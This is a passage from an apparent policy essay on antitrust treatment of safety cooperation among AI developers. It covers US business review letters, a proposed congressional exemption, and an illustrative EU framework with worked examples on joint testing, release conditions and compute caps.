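In the United States, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. During the pandemic, the department promised answers on urgent projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Its 2014 statement on cyber threats is a ready model for sharing technical warnings. Woodward said in September that the department was weighing guidance on AI safety, but contributors to the Chamber's November article were still only hoping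 for it. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the antitrust division, so its position could change. In Congress, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to pass an exemption through the annual defence bill, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* cites an unnamed source who said in September that the bill already included the proposal. As described, the proposed exemption would cover warnings but not a joint slowdown.

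### What an AI safety chapter could contain

The sustainability chapter would be a reasonable first draft of the rules, whichever instrument the Commission chose. The outline below shows what the Commission could take from the chapter. No authority has proposed this text, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Rule in the sustainability chapter | Treatment | Rule for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended list of objectives | Change | A closed list: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
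| Examples of agreements outside the ban | Keep and extend | Add reports of incidents and known weaknesses, and evaluators who only observe |
| A genuine aim does not excuse a disguised cartel | Keep | Name common launch dates, joint surcharges and agreed maximums for safety as restrictions by object |
| Limits on output are not standards | Clarify | A release condition can be a standard if each developer can meet it alone, by its own methods |
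| Open process | Keep and strengthen | An independent body chooses the tests, and small developers below the capability level are exempt |
| No obligation on outsiders, freedom to go higher | Keep | The same |
| No unnecessary exchange of sensitive information | Keep and strengthen | Results for unreleased models go only to the independent body |
| Open access to the finished standard | Change | Controlled access to secret tests, with the same security rules for founders and newcomers |
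| No significant loss of price or quality, or a combined share of up to 20% | Change | Keep both, and count an added delay of more than three weeks as a significant loss of quality |
| Monitoring is optional | Change | Outside checks of compliance are compulsory |
| Collective benefits count if customers substantially share them | Keep | Accept that AI customers are among those whom a catastrophe would harm, but still require proof of their share |
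| Surveys of what customers would pay | Leave out | Rely on evidence from evaluators |
| Cooperation for an "initial phase" | Leave out | A fixed term of two years, renewable on new evidence |
| Competition on one important parameter may be enough | Clarify | Developers must still compete to innovate |
| Informal guidance on novel questions | Keep and speed up | An answer within 30 days |

The closed list uses the four risks that signatories of the AI Act's Code of Practice already examine. Companies would still compete on reliability and other qualities that customers pay for. A closed list might miss a new danger, but the AI Office could add it faster than the Commission could rewrite a chapter.

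A company that wants the chapter's protection would have to accept outside checks, because customers cannot see whether a developer ran its tests. Without checks, a developer could advertise that it follows the standard while skipping the tests to save money.

A three-week limit gives lawyers a definite rule to apply. But any exact number would be somewhat arbitrary, and developers would probably plan their tests to use all the time allowed. An agreement that exceeded the limit would need an individual assessment, as agreements that fall outside the soft safe harbour do.

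The most difficult rule concerns disputed probabilities. The Treaty requires developers to prove that customers receive a fair share of the benefits, so the Commission could not waive that requirement, but it could explain how much evidence it expects. A sensible rule would demand more evidence as the harm to customers grows. If a test delays release by a week and costs almost nothing, a confirmed finding that it reveals real dangers might be enough. If an agreement keeps a model off the market for half a year, developers would need credible estimates that the benefit exceeds the loss, even at the lower end of the range that independent experts consider plausible.

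The Commission's competition staff could not judge such evidence alone. The AI Office and its scientific panel know more about model evaluations, so the competition staff could write the guidance with the AI Office. The Commission is already working this way with the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, on joint guidelines about how their rules interact.

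Worked examples would probably help companies more than the general rules. For the testing standard, the Commission could describe six developers, together accounting for 90% of sales of the most capable models, that adopt tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. An independent institute holds the test questions, and any developer that protects them properly can take part. The tests add ten days to a launch and almost nothing to prices. Such an agreement would be unlikely to restrict competition appreciably.

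In a second example, the same developers promise not to release a model that can break into well-defended systems until the institute confirms that the model's safeguards meet a stated standard. Security companies get early access, and each developer launches as soon as its own safeguards pass. A two-week delay for the first such model would cause little difficulty. If the next model were still waiting after two months, the developers' promise to one another would lapse unless the AI Office confirmed that the danger was serious and unresolved.

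That condition passes the decision to a public authority when the delay becomes expensive. The AI Act would still require each developer to deal with the danger, and any developer could keep waiting on its own. The weakness is that the AI Office would have only two months to reach a conclusion about a model that the developers themselves did not know how to make safe. If it could not, a dangerous model might go on sale, so some supporters of the agreement would reject the time limit.

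The third example would be a joint cap on training compute. The Commission should state that it considers such a cap a restriction by object, that it is unlikely to accept that the cap meets the conditions of the exception, and that developers who want one should ask legislators for it. It could still allow developers to prepare for a law by jointly researching how an inspector might measure the compute used in a training run without seeing the model, provided that they shared the methods and kept their training plans private.
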